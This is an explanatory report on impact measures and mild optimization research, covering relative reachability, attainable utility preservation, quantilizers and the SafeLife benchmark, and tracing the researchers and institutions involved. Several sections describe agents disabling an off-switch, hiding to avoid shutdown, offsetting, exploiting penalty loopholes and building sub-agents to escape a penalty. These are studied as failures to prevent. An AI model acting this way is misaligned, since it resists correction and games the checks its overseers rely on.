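# The researchers who worked on impact measures and mild optimization, and where they went

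## What impact measures and mild optimization are

Impact measures and mild optimization are two ways to design AI agents that stay reasonably safe even when their designers have specified the goal badly. An impact measure is a formula that scores how much an agent's action changes things, and the designer subtracts that score from the agent's reward. Mild optimization means designing an agent to achieve its goal well enough, without searching for the most extreme way to do it. Between about 2012 and 2021, a small group of researchers in Britain and the United States worked out both ideas in some mathematical detail. By the mid-2020s, most of the best-known ones were working on something else.

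### The vase and the penalty

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the standard illustration, an office-cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way. The robot has not malfunctioned. Its reward does not cover vases, so breaking one carries no penalty, and saving even a little time is enough reason to do it. The broken vase is a side effect, meaning a change an agent makes to its surroundings that its task did not require and its reward did not cover.

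A designer can penalize the robot for breaking the vase, but it could also short out a socket or damage the walls, and nobody can list every possible side effect. Amodei and colleagues wanted a remedy that would carry over between tasks, since knocking over furniture is bad in nearly all of them. They also expected side effects to be harmful on average, because people have already arranged their surroundings more or less to their liking.

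With a more powerful agent the omissions matter more. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, pointed out that an AI could filter spam by shutting down the internet. Their proposal was to leave the simple goal as it stands and add a general penalty for changing the world. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, wrote the agent's total reward at each step as

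$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \cdot d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1})$$

Here $r$ is the task reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, where a state is a full description of the surroundings at one moment. The term $d$ measures the distance between the resulting state and a comparison state $s'$, and $\beta$ sets the weight given to that distance.

Krakovna and colleagues used the example of making an omelette to explain why impact should be penalized rather than banned. A rule against irreversible changes would protect the vase, but it would also stop a cooking robot from ever breaking an egg. With a penalty of the right size, the robot would lose more by walking through the vase than it would gain from the few seconds saved, while the large reward for the omelette would still exceed the penalty for breaking eggs. Armstrong and Levinstein added a precaution by capping the task reward but not the penalty,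 so that an enormous gain could not offset an enormous impact.

The template also appears outside this literature. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the value of an action as its outcome minus $\beta$ times the rate of harm relative to a reference action. Its examples include surgery.

### Baselines

An impact measure compares the result of an action with another state of affairs, called the baseline. Choosing the baseline turned out to be harder than it looks.

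The obvious baseline, the state of the room when the robot starts work, fails as soon as anything else in the room moves. Krakovna and colleagues built a toy sushi restaurant in which a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer. Once the customer has eaten, nobody can restore the starting state, so an agent penalized for departures from that state has a reason to take the dish off the belt.

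Comparing the outcome with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing removes that incentive, because the customer eats either way. Armstrong and Levinstein compared against the world in which the AI never turns on. To give that world a definite probability, they imagined the start-up signal passing through a wire with a tiny chance of failure. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) still uses this kind of comparison, drawing the line between helpful and harmful performance at the value people would get with no agent deployed.

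The do-nothing baseline has its own odd consequence, which researchers call offsetting. Imagine a robot that is rewarded for rescuing a vase before it falls off the end of a conveyor belt. If the robot had done nothing, the vase would have broken, so an intact vase counts as a deviation from the baseline, and the robot is penalized for it at every later step. Its best plan is to rescue the vase, collect the reward and put the vase back on the belt.

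Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduced a "stepwise" baseline, which is reset at each step to what would happen if the agent did nothing now. Once the vase is safe, doing nothing leaves it safe, so the agent no longer has a reason to put it back on the belt. But this baseline can miss delayed effects. If a robot places a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole a moment later, and by the time it smashes, the smashed vase is part of the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues addressed this by using a model to simulate what follows if the agent acts and if it doesn't, with the agent idle afterward in both cases, and comparing the two futures.

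Even "doing nothing" takes some care to define. Amodei and colleagues noted that a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box is not being passive.

### Relative reachability

The designer still has to choose the distance $d$. A simple option is to test whether the agent can get back to the baseline state, but this gives the maximum penalty for any irreversible act. A robot that breaks one vase gets the same penalty as if it had broken a hundred, so after the first, the penalty gives it no reason to avoid breaking more.

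Relative reachability penalizes making states harder to reach than they are under the baseline. The formula of Krakovna and colleagues averages the loss over all states:

$$d(x; b) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{y} \max\big(0,\; R(b; y) - R(x; y)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the state the agent's action produced, $b$ is the baseline state, and the sum runs over all $N$ possible states $y$. $R(x; y)$ is the reachability of $y$ from $x$. It equals 0 if the agent can never reach $y$ from $x$, and in the usual version it shrinks as the number of steps needed grows. Taking the maximum with zero means that only losses of reachability relative to the baseline count.

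Suppose a room has one vase, whole or broken, and a robot that can stand on the left or the right, which makes four states. If we ignore travel time, reachability is either 1 or 0. While the vase is whole, the robot can reach all four states. After breaking it, the robot can reach only the two with a broken vase, so the penalty is (1 + 1 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.5. With a second vase there are eight states, and the penalty is still 0.5 for breaking one vase but 0.75 for breaking both. The cruder test gives 1 in either case.

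### Attainable utility preservation

People usually care about what they can do with a room more than about which of its configurations remain reachable. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) is an impact measure that penalizes changes in the agent's ability to achieve a set of other goals. The designer supplies these "auxiliary" goals, and they need not resemble anything that people want. In the form given by Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, and with the current state left out of the notation, the agent's reward for an action $a$ becomes

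$$r_{\text{AUP}}(a) = r(a) - \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big| Q_i(a) - Q_i(\varnothing) \big|$$

$r$ is the task reward and $n$ the number of auxiliary goals. $Q_i(a)$ is the most that the agent could expect to score on goal $i$ from then on if it took action $a$ now and afterwards pursued goal $i$ as well as possible. The symbol $\varnothing$ stands for doing nothing. The penalty is therefore the average absolute difference between the value of acting and the value of doing nothing, multiplied by a weight $\lambda$. (The 2019 version divided the sum of the differences by a scaling term instead of taking an average.)

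Suppose the cleaning robot has two auxiliary goals, "keep the vase standing" and "be near the window". It can cross the room by knocking over the vase or by going around it. Going around takes longer, so it earns slightly less task reward. The figures below are invented.

| Action | Vase goal | Window goal | Penalty | Task reward | Total at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
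| Through the vase | 0 | 7 | (10 + 1)/2 = 5.5 | 5 | −0.5 |
| Around the vase | 10 | 7 | (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5 | 4 | 3.5 |

Without the penalty, the robot goes through the vase, because that route scores 5 and the detour scores 4. With a penalty weight of $\lambda = 1$, it goes around. If the weight is below 0.2, the robot still breaks the vase, and if it is above 8, even the detour scores less than zero, so the robot stays where it is.

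The choice of auxiliary goals matters too. Without the vase goal in the table, both routes carry a penalty of 1, so the agent takes the faster route and breaks the vase. Turner and colleagues expected this to happen seldom with a reasonable number of goals, even random ones, because an agent that can achieve one goal tends to be able to achieve others. For example, damaged factory equipment makes it harder to produce almost anything. If that is right, an agent that preserves its ability to pursue many arbitrary goals will probably preserve its ability to pursue the correct one, which nobody has managed to write down.

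AUP also penalizes the robot in the table for getting closer to the window, which is a gain in ability. Turner and colleagues defended this counterintuitive penalty with the case of an off-switch. Suppose the designers are about to shut the robot down. It can achieve a great deal afterwards if it hides, but very little if it does nothing. Hiding therefore increases its ability relative to doing nothing, so a penalty on losses alone would not penalize hiding. Penalizing gains is the main difference between AUP and relative reachability, which counts only decreases. The 2019 paper treats relative reachability as a special case of AUP.

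### Mild optimization and the quantilizer

An agent that maximizes its reward minus a penalty is still a maximizer, so it will look as hard for gaps in the penalty as for gaps in the task reward. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, gave the example of an AI that is told to make only 1,000 paperclips and spends all its resources making sure there really are 1,000. They wanted a system that does not "try so hard". *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) covers similar proposals under the name "limited optimization". The intuition behind them is that an agent needs more optimization to discover how to cheat its reward than to discover the behaviour its designers intended.

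An agent told to stop at "good enough" may still pursue its goal to an extreme. Taylor and colleagues considered a system that accepts any plan with a 99.9% chance of producing at least 1,234,567 paperclips. The first plan it finds might be to make as many paperclips as physically possible, and it would accept that plan because it meets the threshold.

Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at MIRI, proposed the quantilizer. This agent ranks the actions in a trusted distribution by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction $q$, whereas a maximizer would pick the single best action. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the work, suggests using a distribution that weights actions by how likely a human would be to take them. With $q = 1$, the agent imitates the human. As $q$ shrinks towards zero, it approaches a maximizer restricted to actions that a human might take.

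The attraction is a guarantee about harms that nobody has described. Write $\gamma(a)$ for the probability of action $a$ under the trusted distribution and $c(a)$ for its unknown cost. Discarding everything outside the top share $q$ can make a surviving action at most $1/q$ times as likely as before, a property that Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, proves formally. So if $Q(a)$ is the quantilizer's probability of choosing $a$,

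$$\mathbb{E}_Q[c] = \sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \sum_a \frac{\gamma(a)}{q}\,c(a) = \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_\gamma[c]$$

The quantilizer's expected cost is at most $1/q$ times that of the trusted distribution, which for $q = 0.1$ means at most ten times.

Suppose an AI trader chooses among 1,000 equally likely plans, one of which crashes the market at a cost of 1,000,000 while the others do no harm. Picking at random from all of them has an expected cost of 1,000. A 0.1-quantilizer picks at random from the 100 plans with the highest expected profit. If the crash plan is among them, the agent picks it one time in a hundred, for an expected cost of 10,000, which is exactly the bound. If the crash plan has the highest expected profit, a maximizer picks it every time, and so does a quantilizer with $q = 0.001$, because it keeps only one plan. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares $q$ to a knob that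 seems to improve performance as one turns it, while the risk rises until the agent fails, possibly all at once.

The inequality also requires that costs are never negative. Large hidden benefits from some actions can cancel out large hidden harms from others in the trusted distribution's average, but the top tenth may contain only the harms. Carey showed that the guarantee fails when hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad.

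### Where the work happened

Four institutions come up repeatedly in this report. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, worked mainly on the theory of very capable future agents. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), where Armstrong worked, belonged to the Faculty of Philosophy at Oxford. DeepMind, Google's AI company, had a safety team in London, where Krakovna developed relative reachability. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), which the computer scientist Stuart Russell founded at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2016, studied how machines can act on human preferences that they do not fully know. Alexander Turner, the lead author on AUP, was at a fifth institution, Oregon State University, when the two AUP papers appeared.

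### Three explanations for the neglect

Researchers may have dropped these ideas because they reached a verdict against them, meaning a stated view that the approach is intractable or would not help even if it succeeded. If verdicts caused the neglect, they should come before the departures. The organisations should also not have looked for successors, since few managers recruit for work they believe is a dead end.

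A small field can also fade without anyone deciding whether the work is any good, because the few people who know how to do it take other jobs. If that happened, we would expect the work to stop when particular researchers leave for reasons unrelated to its merits, with no refutation around that time. A personnel move here means leaving an organisation. A researcher who changes topic but stays at the same organisation is a separate case, because the employer still has someone who could do the work.

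Such cases would fit a third possibility, that people left for a more attractive idea. If so, we would expect authors to change topic soon after the new subject opens up, without changing employer, and to write much in favour of the new subject but little against the old one.

More than one of these causes can apply at once, and dates are not always enough to tell them apart. A researcher may doubt an approach for a year before saying so publicly, or may work out the case against it only after starting on something else. A judgment that someone published while still working on the topic is therefore better evidence than one they published after leaving.

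## Who wrote the papers

By the end of 2020, twenty people had written the eight main papers on impact measures and mild optimization. Only six had written more than one, and all six worked at DeepMind or Oregon State University.

These totals depend on which papers are counted. A paper is on the list if it came out by the end of 2020 and its main contribution was a general way for an agent to limit its own side effects or optimization, or a test bed for such methods. "General" means that nobody has to tell the agent which effects to avoid. The list leaves out broad research agendas, follow-up tests of existing methods, and work like that of Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018), whose agent asks a supervisor which features of its surroundings it may change.

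Three of the eight papers have not been mentioned yet. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019), Rohin Shah and four co-authors had an agent infer what people want from the state of a room when it arrives. If a vase is still standing in a busy room, people have presumably been taking care to walk around it. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), by Wainwright and Eckersley, introduced a computer game for measuring side effects. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues rewarded an agent for remaining able to do possible later tasks.

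| Year | Authors | Employers | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| From about 2012 | Armstrong (forum posts, not in the count) | FHI, MIRI | Early arguments about reduced impact |
| 2015, public copy 2017 | Armstrong, Levinstein | FHI; Armstrong also MIRI | A general penalty on changing the world, with several candidate definitions |
| 2015, workshop 2016 | Taylor | MIRI | The quantilizer |
| 2018, revised 2019 | Krakovna, Orseau, Kumar, Martic, Legg | DeepMind | Relative reachability; the division of a penalty into baseline and distance |
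| 2019 | Turner, Hadfield-Menell, Tadepalli | Oregon State; Hadfield-Menell at UC Berkeley | AUP and the stepwise baseline |
| 2019 | Shah, Krasheninnikov, Alexander, Abbeel, Dragan | UC Berkeley (Shah, Abbeel, Dragan) | Reading preferences off the starting state |
| 2019 | Wainwright, Eckersley | Partnership on AI, a non-profit in San Francisco | The SafeLife benchmark |
| 2020 | Turner, Ratzlaff, Tadepalli | Oregon State | AUP in large, randomly generated levels |
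| 2020 | Krakovna, Orseau, Ngo, Martic, Legg | DeepMind | A side-effect penalty derived from possible future tasks |

The repeat authors are Krakovna, Orseau, Martic and Legg at DeepMind, and Turner and Tadepalli at Oregon State. A looser rule would also include MIRI's 2016 agenda, the paper by Zhang and colleagues, and a 2018 web project by Leech, Kubicki, Cooper and McGrath that supplied some of the test environments described below. This would raise the number of authors from twenty to thirty, but the number of repeat authors only from six to seven, because Taylor also co-wrote the agenda.

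Six people also worked on the topic for more than two years, judging by the dates of their first and last public work up to the end of 2020, but they are not quite the same six. The four DeepMind researchers qualify, since they posted the first version of relative reachability in June 2018 and the future tasks paper came out in late 2020. So does Turner, who started in spring 2018. Tadepalli does not, with two papers slightly less than two years apart. The sixth is Armstrong, who has only one paper on the list but whose forum posts continued into 2020. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) summarizes one of his 2020 posts, on agents that build other agents. An agent that a penalty stops from increasing its own abilities can build a second agent that the penalty does not cover. A penalty on losing abilities does not have this loophole.

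### The early theory

Armstrong and Levinstein's paper is dated 2015 on its title page, but the public copy dates from May 2017. It contains no experiments. Its footnotes link to seven posts on LessWrong, a discussion forum popular with AI safety researchers, and four of those posts are about one unsolved problem, discussed below.

Much of the paper is a search for a definition of impact. Every action rearranges atoms, so a penalty on physical change as such would forbid everything. Armstrong and Levinstein suggested describing the world by billions of unrelated measurements, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness at the South Pole and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. The penalty would then be

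$$R = \max_{w} \big| P(V_w \mid X) - P(V_w \mid \neg X) \big|$$

where $X$ is the event that the AI gets switched on, $\neg X$ is the event that it does not, and $V_w$ is the list of values that the measurements take in a possible world $w$. In words, the penalty is the largest difference that switching on the AI makes to the probability of any combination of measurements. Nobody has to take the measurements, because the AI only needs to estimate them. The hope was that an AI could hardly seize power without disturbing some of them.

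In another of their definitions, impact depends on whether learning that the AI was on would change the expected score of any of a large set of utility functions. AUP is similar, but it is based on what the agent itself could achieve. They also defined impact as detectability, measured by how much of the historical record an ideal observer would have to read, decades later, to tell whether the AI had ever run.

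Armstrong and Levinstein also worried about how to get useful work out of such a system. The obvious method is to start with a very heavy penalty, under which the AI does nothing, and reduce it until the AI does something helpful. They pointed out that a safe and useful setting may not exist. The designers might reduce the penalty a million times without effect, and then the next small reduction might take the AI straight from idle to dangerous.

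One of their ways around this uses two AIs to deflect an asteroid with a laser. Aiming the laser requires two coordinates, and each AI computes one. Each AI's objective covers only worlds in which the other is switched off. In those worlds the laser misses, so supplying a correct coordinate changes very little. Both AIs therefore supply correct coordinates, and the laser hits. The scheme fails if the two can observe each other. Repairing it would require extending an AI's definition of "low impact" from worlds where the other AI is off to worlds where it is on, and the four forum posts deal with how that can go wrong. For example, the rule "if the other AI is off, nothing happens; if it is on, a nuclear war starts" describes perfectly low impact in worlds where the other AI is off.

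Taylor wrote the quantilizer paper alone. MIRI announced it in November 2015, ahead of a workshop on AI, ethics and society at AAAI-16, a large AI conference. Of the eight papers, it is the only one on mild optimization. Both of the DeepMind group's papers cite it but take a different approach. Krakovna and colleagues noted in 2020 that a quantilizer will still pick harmful actions some of the time.

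### Relative reachability in gridworlds

From 2018 on, the work became experimental. The researchers at DeepMind used gridworlds, small boards on which an agent moves one square at a time. Their agents learned by tabular Q-learning, in which an agent keeps a table of estimates of how much reward each action leads to in each state and corrects them by trial and error.

Krakovna and colleagues used three main boards. Two of them, Sushi and Vase, are the conveyor-belt scenes described earlier. In Sushi, the agent should leave a customer's dish alone, and in Vase, it should rescue a vase and not put it back. In Box, a box blocks the way to the goal. If the agent takes the shortest route, it pushes the box into a corner, where it gets stuck, while on a slightly longer route it pushes the box to the right, where it can still move it. Strictly speaking, neither push is reversible, because the agent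 ends up on the other side of the box.

The team combined each of three baselines with each of three distances. The baselines were the starting state, the state that would have resulted if the agent had never acted, and the stepwise baseline. The distances were plain unreachability of the baseline state, relative reachability, and the AUP distance. The team also varied whether states that take longer to reach count for less, and whether the penalty covers only losses or both losses and gains.

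Each agent played 10,000 rounds. It explored at random less and less over the first 9,000 rounds, and not at all in the last 1,000. For every combination, the team tried eight penalty weights between 0.1 and 300, kept the best, and averaged over 20 runs. A score of 1 means the desired behaviour and 0 means the undesired behaviour.

An agent with no penalty at all scored 0.8 on Sushi and 0.98 on Vase, since neither task rewards it for misbehaving. These boards therefore test mainly whether a penalty causes harm, and some penalties did:

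- **Sushi:** With the starting state as baseline, relative reachability and AUP both made the agent take the dish off the belt, for a score of 0. Every penalty with either of the other baselines came close to 1.
- **Vase:** With the baseline in which the agent never acts, many of the penalties made it rescue the vase and then put it back. The exceptions were mostly penalties that ignored travel time and counted only losses. The agent can reverse the rescue, so these penalties charge nothing for it and leave nothing to offset. Every penalty with the stepwise baseline did well.

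Of the three, only Box had the unpenalized agent scoring 0. Plain unreachability also scored 0 there with every baseline, because both pushes draw the maximum penalty, which leaves the agent no reason to take the longer route. Relative reachability and AUP scored close to 1 with all three baselines.

A fourth board, borrowed from Turner, lets the agent disable an off-switch that would otherwise stop it before it reaches the goal. With the never-acting baseline, agents using relative reachability or AUP disabled the switch when they were penalized only for losses, and left it alone when they were also penalized for gains. The team had no results on this board for its own stepwise method, whose calculation assumes the environment has no randomness. It also warned that penalizing gains can discourage an agent from making changes that people want.

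These were favourable conditions. The team chose each penalty weight using a hidden score that reflects what the designer really wants, and a designer in the field would not have that score. The agents also had a perfect simulator to work out what would happen if they did nothing. Relative reachability in its exact form needs an estimate for every pair of states, so a board with 1,000 states needs a million estimates. Krakovna and colleagues called the experiments a proof of concept and said that the exact measure would not be tractable in anything more complex than a gridworld.

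They also pointed out a weakness in the stepwise baseline. If an agent is driving on a winding road, doing nothing at any moment would cause a crash. Compared with a crash, spilling coffee in the car brings no penalty, so the agent has no reason to avoid it.

### AUP in five gridworlds

The first AUP paper used five boards, four of them from earlier work. "Options" is DeepMind's box puzzle, and "Offset" is the vase on the belt. The web project by Leech and colleagues supplied "Damage", in which the agent should not bump into a pacing human, and "Interference", in which it should not stop a pallet on its way to a human. "Correction", the off-switch board, was new, and DeepMind later borrowed it.

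Turner and colleagues gave the agent 30 auxiliary goals, each assigning a random number between 0 and 1 to every state of the board. Over 6,000 rounds, the agent learned how well it could do on these goals, moving entirely at random for the first 4,000. It earned 1 point for completing its task and lost 2 if it caused the side effect, but it could not see the deduction.

They compared AUP with relative reachability, an agent with no penalty, and versions of AUP that each differed in one design choice. Most of the agents planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the board, but the unpenalized agent and the "model-free" version of AUP had no such model.

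| Agent | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Relative reachability (2018 version) | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP, model-free | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| AUP, never-acting baseline | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
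| AUP, losses only | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |

The first two rows show AUP doing better than relative reachability, but Turner and colleagues tested the 2018 version of relative reachability, which used the never-acting baseline and counted only losses. They expected it to pass all five boards too if it used the stepwise baseline and counted gains. So the table is good evidence for those two choices but little evidence on whether auxiliary goals are better than reachable states.

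The model-free agent failed on Correction because its penalty for disabling the off switch was too small. Suppose the only auxiliary goal is to stay switched on, which gives 1 point per step, with each later step counting for 0.996 of the one before. The agent has two steps in which to disable the switch. Disabling it at once is worth $1/(1-0.996) = 250$. Doing nothing for one step and disabling it on the next is worth $0.996/(1-0.996) = 249$. The penalty is the difference, which is only 1, even though an agent that never disables the switch is shut down and gets nothing. The full AUP agent avoided this mistake because it compared acting once and then waiting with waiting throughout, which leads to shutdown. The version with the starting-state baseline also planned ahead, but it failed for the same reason as the model-free agent, because it compared the outcome with the starting state, in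 which the agent could still disable the switch.

The penalty weight $\lambda$ also had a sharp upper limit. Finishing the task ends the round, so the agent can no longer achieve any of its auxiliary goals. The 2019 formula divides the penalty by the agent's total ability to achieve those goals, so this loss comes to exactly 1 before weighting. The agent therefore gets $1 - \lambda$ for finishing, and it never finished when $\lambda$ was above 1. The experiments used 0.67.

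The most surprising result was that five random auxiliary goals were enough on the Options board. If an agent's ability to achieve one goal had nothing to do with its ability to achieve another, the experimenters would have had to draw an enormous number of goals before one happened to resemble "don't have side effects". Turner and colleagues took this as support for the idea that abilities rise and fall together, on which AUP depends, though the boards had only a few dozen states.

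### SafeLife

Wainwright and Eckersley built SafeLife because researchers were testing safety methods on small handmade boards, where a method can succeed by being tailored to the board. SafeLife generates its levels at random and runs them by the rules of Conway's Game of Life. Each cell on a grid lives or dies depending on how many of its neighbours are alive, so a small disturbance can spread a long way.

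The agent walks around in this world, adding and removing cells. It earns three points for each living cell it creates on a blue square, one for each red cell it removes, and one for leaving through the exit. Green patterns don't affect the score, but they are fragile and often in the way. To measure side effects, Wainwright and Eckersley compared the final layout of green cells with the layout that would have developed without the agent. They based the difference on how many cells would have to move, and how far, to turn one layout into the other. Some levels contain "spawners", which keep producing new cells at random, so the researchers averaged each layout over 1,000 successive states. The agents they trained on points alone scored well but did a lot of damage.

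SafeLife was much harder for AUP than the gridworlds. It has billions of states, too many to give each one a random number and learn from the result. Turner and colleagues instead let the agent move at random for 100,000 steps and used its observations to train an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress its input and then reconstruct it. The autoencoder compressed each observation to a single number, and the only auxiliary goal was to make that number large. The agent spent a million steps learning to pursue this goal, then another 3.9 million learning the real task as the penalty weight rose from 0.001 to 0.1.

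For comparison, they trained agents without a penalty, using PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. They also tried a simple penalty on every cell that differed from its starting value. There were four tasks, and each agent trained on sets of eight random levels. The figures below are for the end of training.

| Task | AUP's reward against PPO | AUP's side effects against PPO | Simple change penalty |
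|---|---|---|---|
| Create patterns, easy levels | higher | 27.8% | few side effects, less reward than AUP |
| Remove red patterns | about equal | about 75% | far fewer side effects than AUP, less reward |
| Create patterns, more green cells | lower | 63% | fewer side effects than AUP, less reward |
| Create patterns, with spawners | 111% | 39% | usually no reward at all |

AUP earned more reward than the unpenalized agent on two of the four tasks, although Wainwright and Eckersley had speculated that an agent must give up some performance to avoid side effects. The penalty may have happened to guide AUP's learning on those tasks. AUP also took little compute, about eight hours of GPU time per trial compared with six for PPO.

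The simple penalty beat AUP on side effects in two tasks. Levels without spawners hardly change by themselves, so counting altered cells comes close to the official score. AUP's clearest advantage was in the levels with spawners, where everything changes and the simple penalty made the agent wander erratically. The main results come from the levels the agents trained on. In separate runs on the easy creation task, Turner and colleagues gave the agent a new level in every round. Side effects tended to increase with the number of levels, though AUP's worst setting still did less damage than PPO.

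In the gridworlds, adding auxiliary goals had reduced side effects, but in SafeLife one goal worked well and four or eight did worse. They suspected that one goal is enough because wrecking a pattern makes most goals harder to achieve, but they could not explain why adding more made the results worse. The results were also still sensitive to the penalty weight. At 0.5 the agent became more cautious, and at higher values it stopped moving.

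### Future tasks

The last DeepMind paper on the list returns to small gridworlds and argues that side effects matter because people may later want the agent to do a different task in the same environment. While working on its current task, the agent therefore earns an extra reward, which is larger the faster it could reach a randomly chosen goal state.

Taken alone, this reward would bring back the sushi problem, because a dish that the customer has eaten is no use for later tasks. Krakovna and colleagues added an imaginary second agent that has done nothing so far. Both agents set off for the random goal, and the reward comes only when both have arrived. In a world without randomness its value is

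$$V = \gamma^{\max(n,\, n')}$$

where $n$ is the number of steps the real agent needs, $n'$ is the number the idle one needs, and $\gamma$ is a discount slightly below 1. Suppose the idle agent needs five steps. If the real agent needs eight, the reward falls to $\gamma^8$. If it needs only three, it still gets $\gamma^5$. The agent loses by making the goal harder to reach but gains nothing by making it easier, so it has no reason to save the sushi.

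Without randomness, this reward gives an agent the same incentives as relative reachability. The advance was that the group could now derive a penalty it had previously justified by its results. The group described the older penalties, including its own, as "somewhat ad-hoc".

The paper also argued against the stepwise baseline, which the same group had recommended a year earlier. Suppose an agent has to leave a house to go to the store, and the wind will knock over a vase if the agent leaves the door open. A stepwise penalty with simulated futures counts the broken vase against the agent when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterward. Once the door is open, the vase breaks by default, so the agent gains nothing by closing it. The group now preferred to compare outcomes with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing from the start, a baseline Turner had rejected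 because of offsetting. By late 2020, the two most active teams disagreed about a basic design choice, and Wainwright and Eckersley had called the best baseline for training an unsolved problem.

An agent with the new reward passed the tests on the Sushi, Vase and Box boards. The group then tried a version of the puzzle game Sokoban in which the agent collects coins and can wedge boxes against walls to save time. With two boxes, an ordinary agent wedged both, and an agent with the exact future-task reward wedged neither. With three boxes, the exact method ran out of memory. A neural-network approximation could handle that board but still averaged about one side effect per round, compared with three for the ordinary agent.

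### Who worked with whom

The twenty authors fall into six groups that share no members. The lead authors were Armstrong, Taylor, Krakovna, Turner, Shah and Wainwright. Only Krakovna's and Turner's groups produced a second paper that meets the rule. Hadfield-Menell, at Berkeley, was the only outsider to join either group.

In other ways the groups were close. Each of the six lead authors is thanked in at least one of the four DeepMind and AUP papers. Krakovna commented on both AUP papers and Turner on both DeepMind papers. Armstrong and Shah are each thanked in three of the four, Wainwright in both 2020 papers, and Taylor in the relative reachability paper.

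Ideas also moved between the groups. The AUP distance builds on the first version of relative reachability, and DeepMind then adopted Turner's stepwise baseline in its revised version. SafeLife scores side effects using DeepMind's division of an impact measure into a baseline and a distance, and Turner's group later used SafeLife.

Some of these people also had ties through jobs or earlier work. Turner was Tadepalli's doctoral student at Oregon State and also worked for CHAI at Berkeley. Orseau and Armstrong had written a paper together in 2016 on agents that let people interrupt them. Hadfield-Menell, Abbeel and Dragan had written several papers with Stuart Russell on how machines can learn what people want.

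If a lead author left, the other groups would also lose one of the few people who read their drafts closely.

### Hours and unpublished work

The authors did not all contribute equally, which a list of names doesn't show. Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, is listed alongside Krakovna, who was first author of both DeepMind papers. Some people were also authors of one paper and helpers on another. Kumar co-wrote the revised relative reachability paper, then gave detailed feedback on the text and code of the future tasks paper without being an author. Ratzlaff was mentioned in the acknowledgements of the first AUP paper, then contributed equally with Turner to the second.

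Much of the work never became a paper. Turner spent about 700 hours over about nine months writing and illustrating "Reframing Impact", a series of posts that explains AUP and the thinking behind it to a general audience. There are no comparable figures for the other authors. The paper count leaves out both this series and abandoned projects, so a researcher with one paper, such as Taylor, may have spent much longer on the subject than the dates suggest.

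## How the organisations staffed the topic

Of the four institutions, MIRI left the fullest record of its staffing. Each year it announced who would work on what and forecast how much progress they would make, and it usually graded the forecasts later. In 2016 it made impact measures and mild optimization part of an official research programme with a leader and a team. By the end of 2017, the leader and two of the other three authors had left, and MIRI did not rebuild the team.

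### The 2016 agenda

Taylor led the programme, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, and wrote its agenda with Eliezer Yudkowsky, Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch. The agenda listed eight problems, including how to get a system to imitate a person and how to get it to act in ways an overseer can check. Impact measures were sixth on the list and mild optimization seventh, and MIRI called both "under-explored". It described the breadth of the list as a hedge in case some of the problems turned out to be unsolvable.

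The plan split MIRI's research time about evenly between the new agenda and "agent foundations", an older programme on the mathematics of reasoning and decision-making. In August, MIRI (2016) named five people for the new work: Taylor, LaVictoire, Critch, Armstrong and Ryan Carey. The team was smaller than this list suggests, because Armstrong's main job was at FHI, and Carey had not started yet and was joining in a junior, fixed-term post. MIRI didn't say who would take which problem. By the following March it had seven research fellows and assistant fellows. If half their time was spread evenly over the agenda's eight problems, impact measures and mild optimization together had slightly less than one full-time researcher.

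The agenda also depended on particular people from the start, so it was unlikely to continue if they left. MIRI had hired LaVictoire, Taylor and Critch in 2015, when its research team grew from three to six. Nate Soares, who set MIRI's strategy, took public questions in October 2016 in *Ask MIRI Anything (AMA)*. He described the new programme as a natural result of hiring researchers "with their own perspectives" rather than a change of strategy.

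### What the team worked on

Very little of the published work that followed was about side effects. Taylor gave a talk on the agenda in 2016, which MIRI later posted as *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*. The talk covers impact measures and mild optimization in a few sentences each, using the example of a robot whose task is to put a sandwich in a room. Walking over and making one has a 99.9% chance of success, but the robot can raise that to 99.9999% by making sure nobody switches it off.

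The only problem that Taylor treated in technical detail was ambiguity identification, which means getting a system to notice when its training data does not settle the answer. A classifier that has seen only house cats and dogs should ask a person about a wild cat. Taylor's approach assumed that the system starts with probabilities $Q$ that are wrong in some unknown way, and that some better set of probabilities $P$ exists. The two had to satisfy

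$$Q(f) \ge \frac{1}{k}\,P(f)$$

for every hypothesis $f$, so that the system never dismisses a possibility that $P$ takes seriously. This resembles the quantilizer's guarantee. If costs are never negative, the expected cost under $P$ is at most $k$ times the cost the system calculates for itself. Taylor worked on this with Carey's help, and later thought it was probably a dead end.

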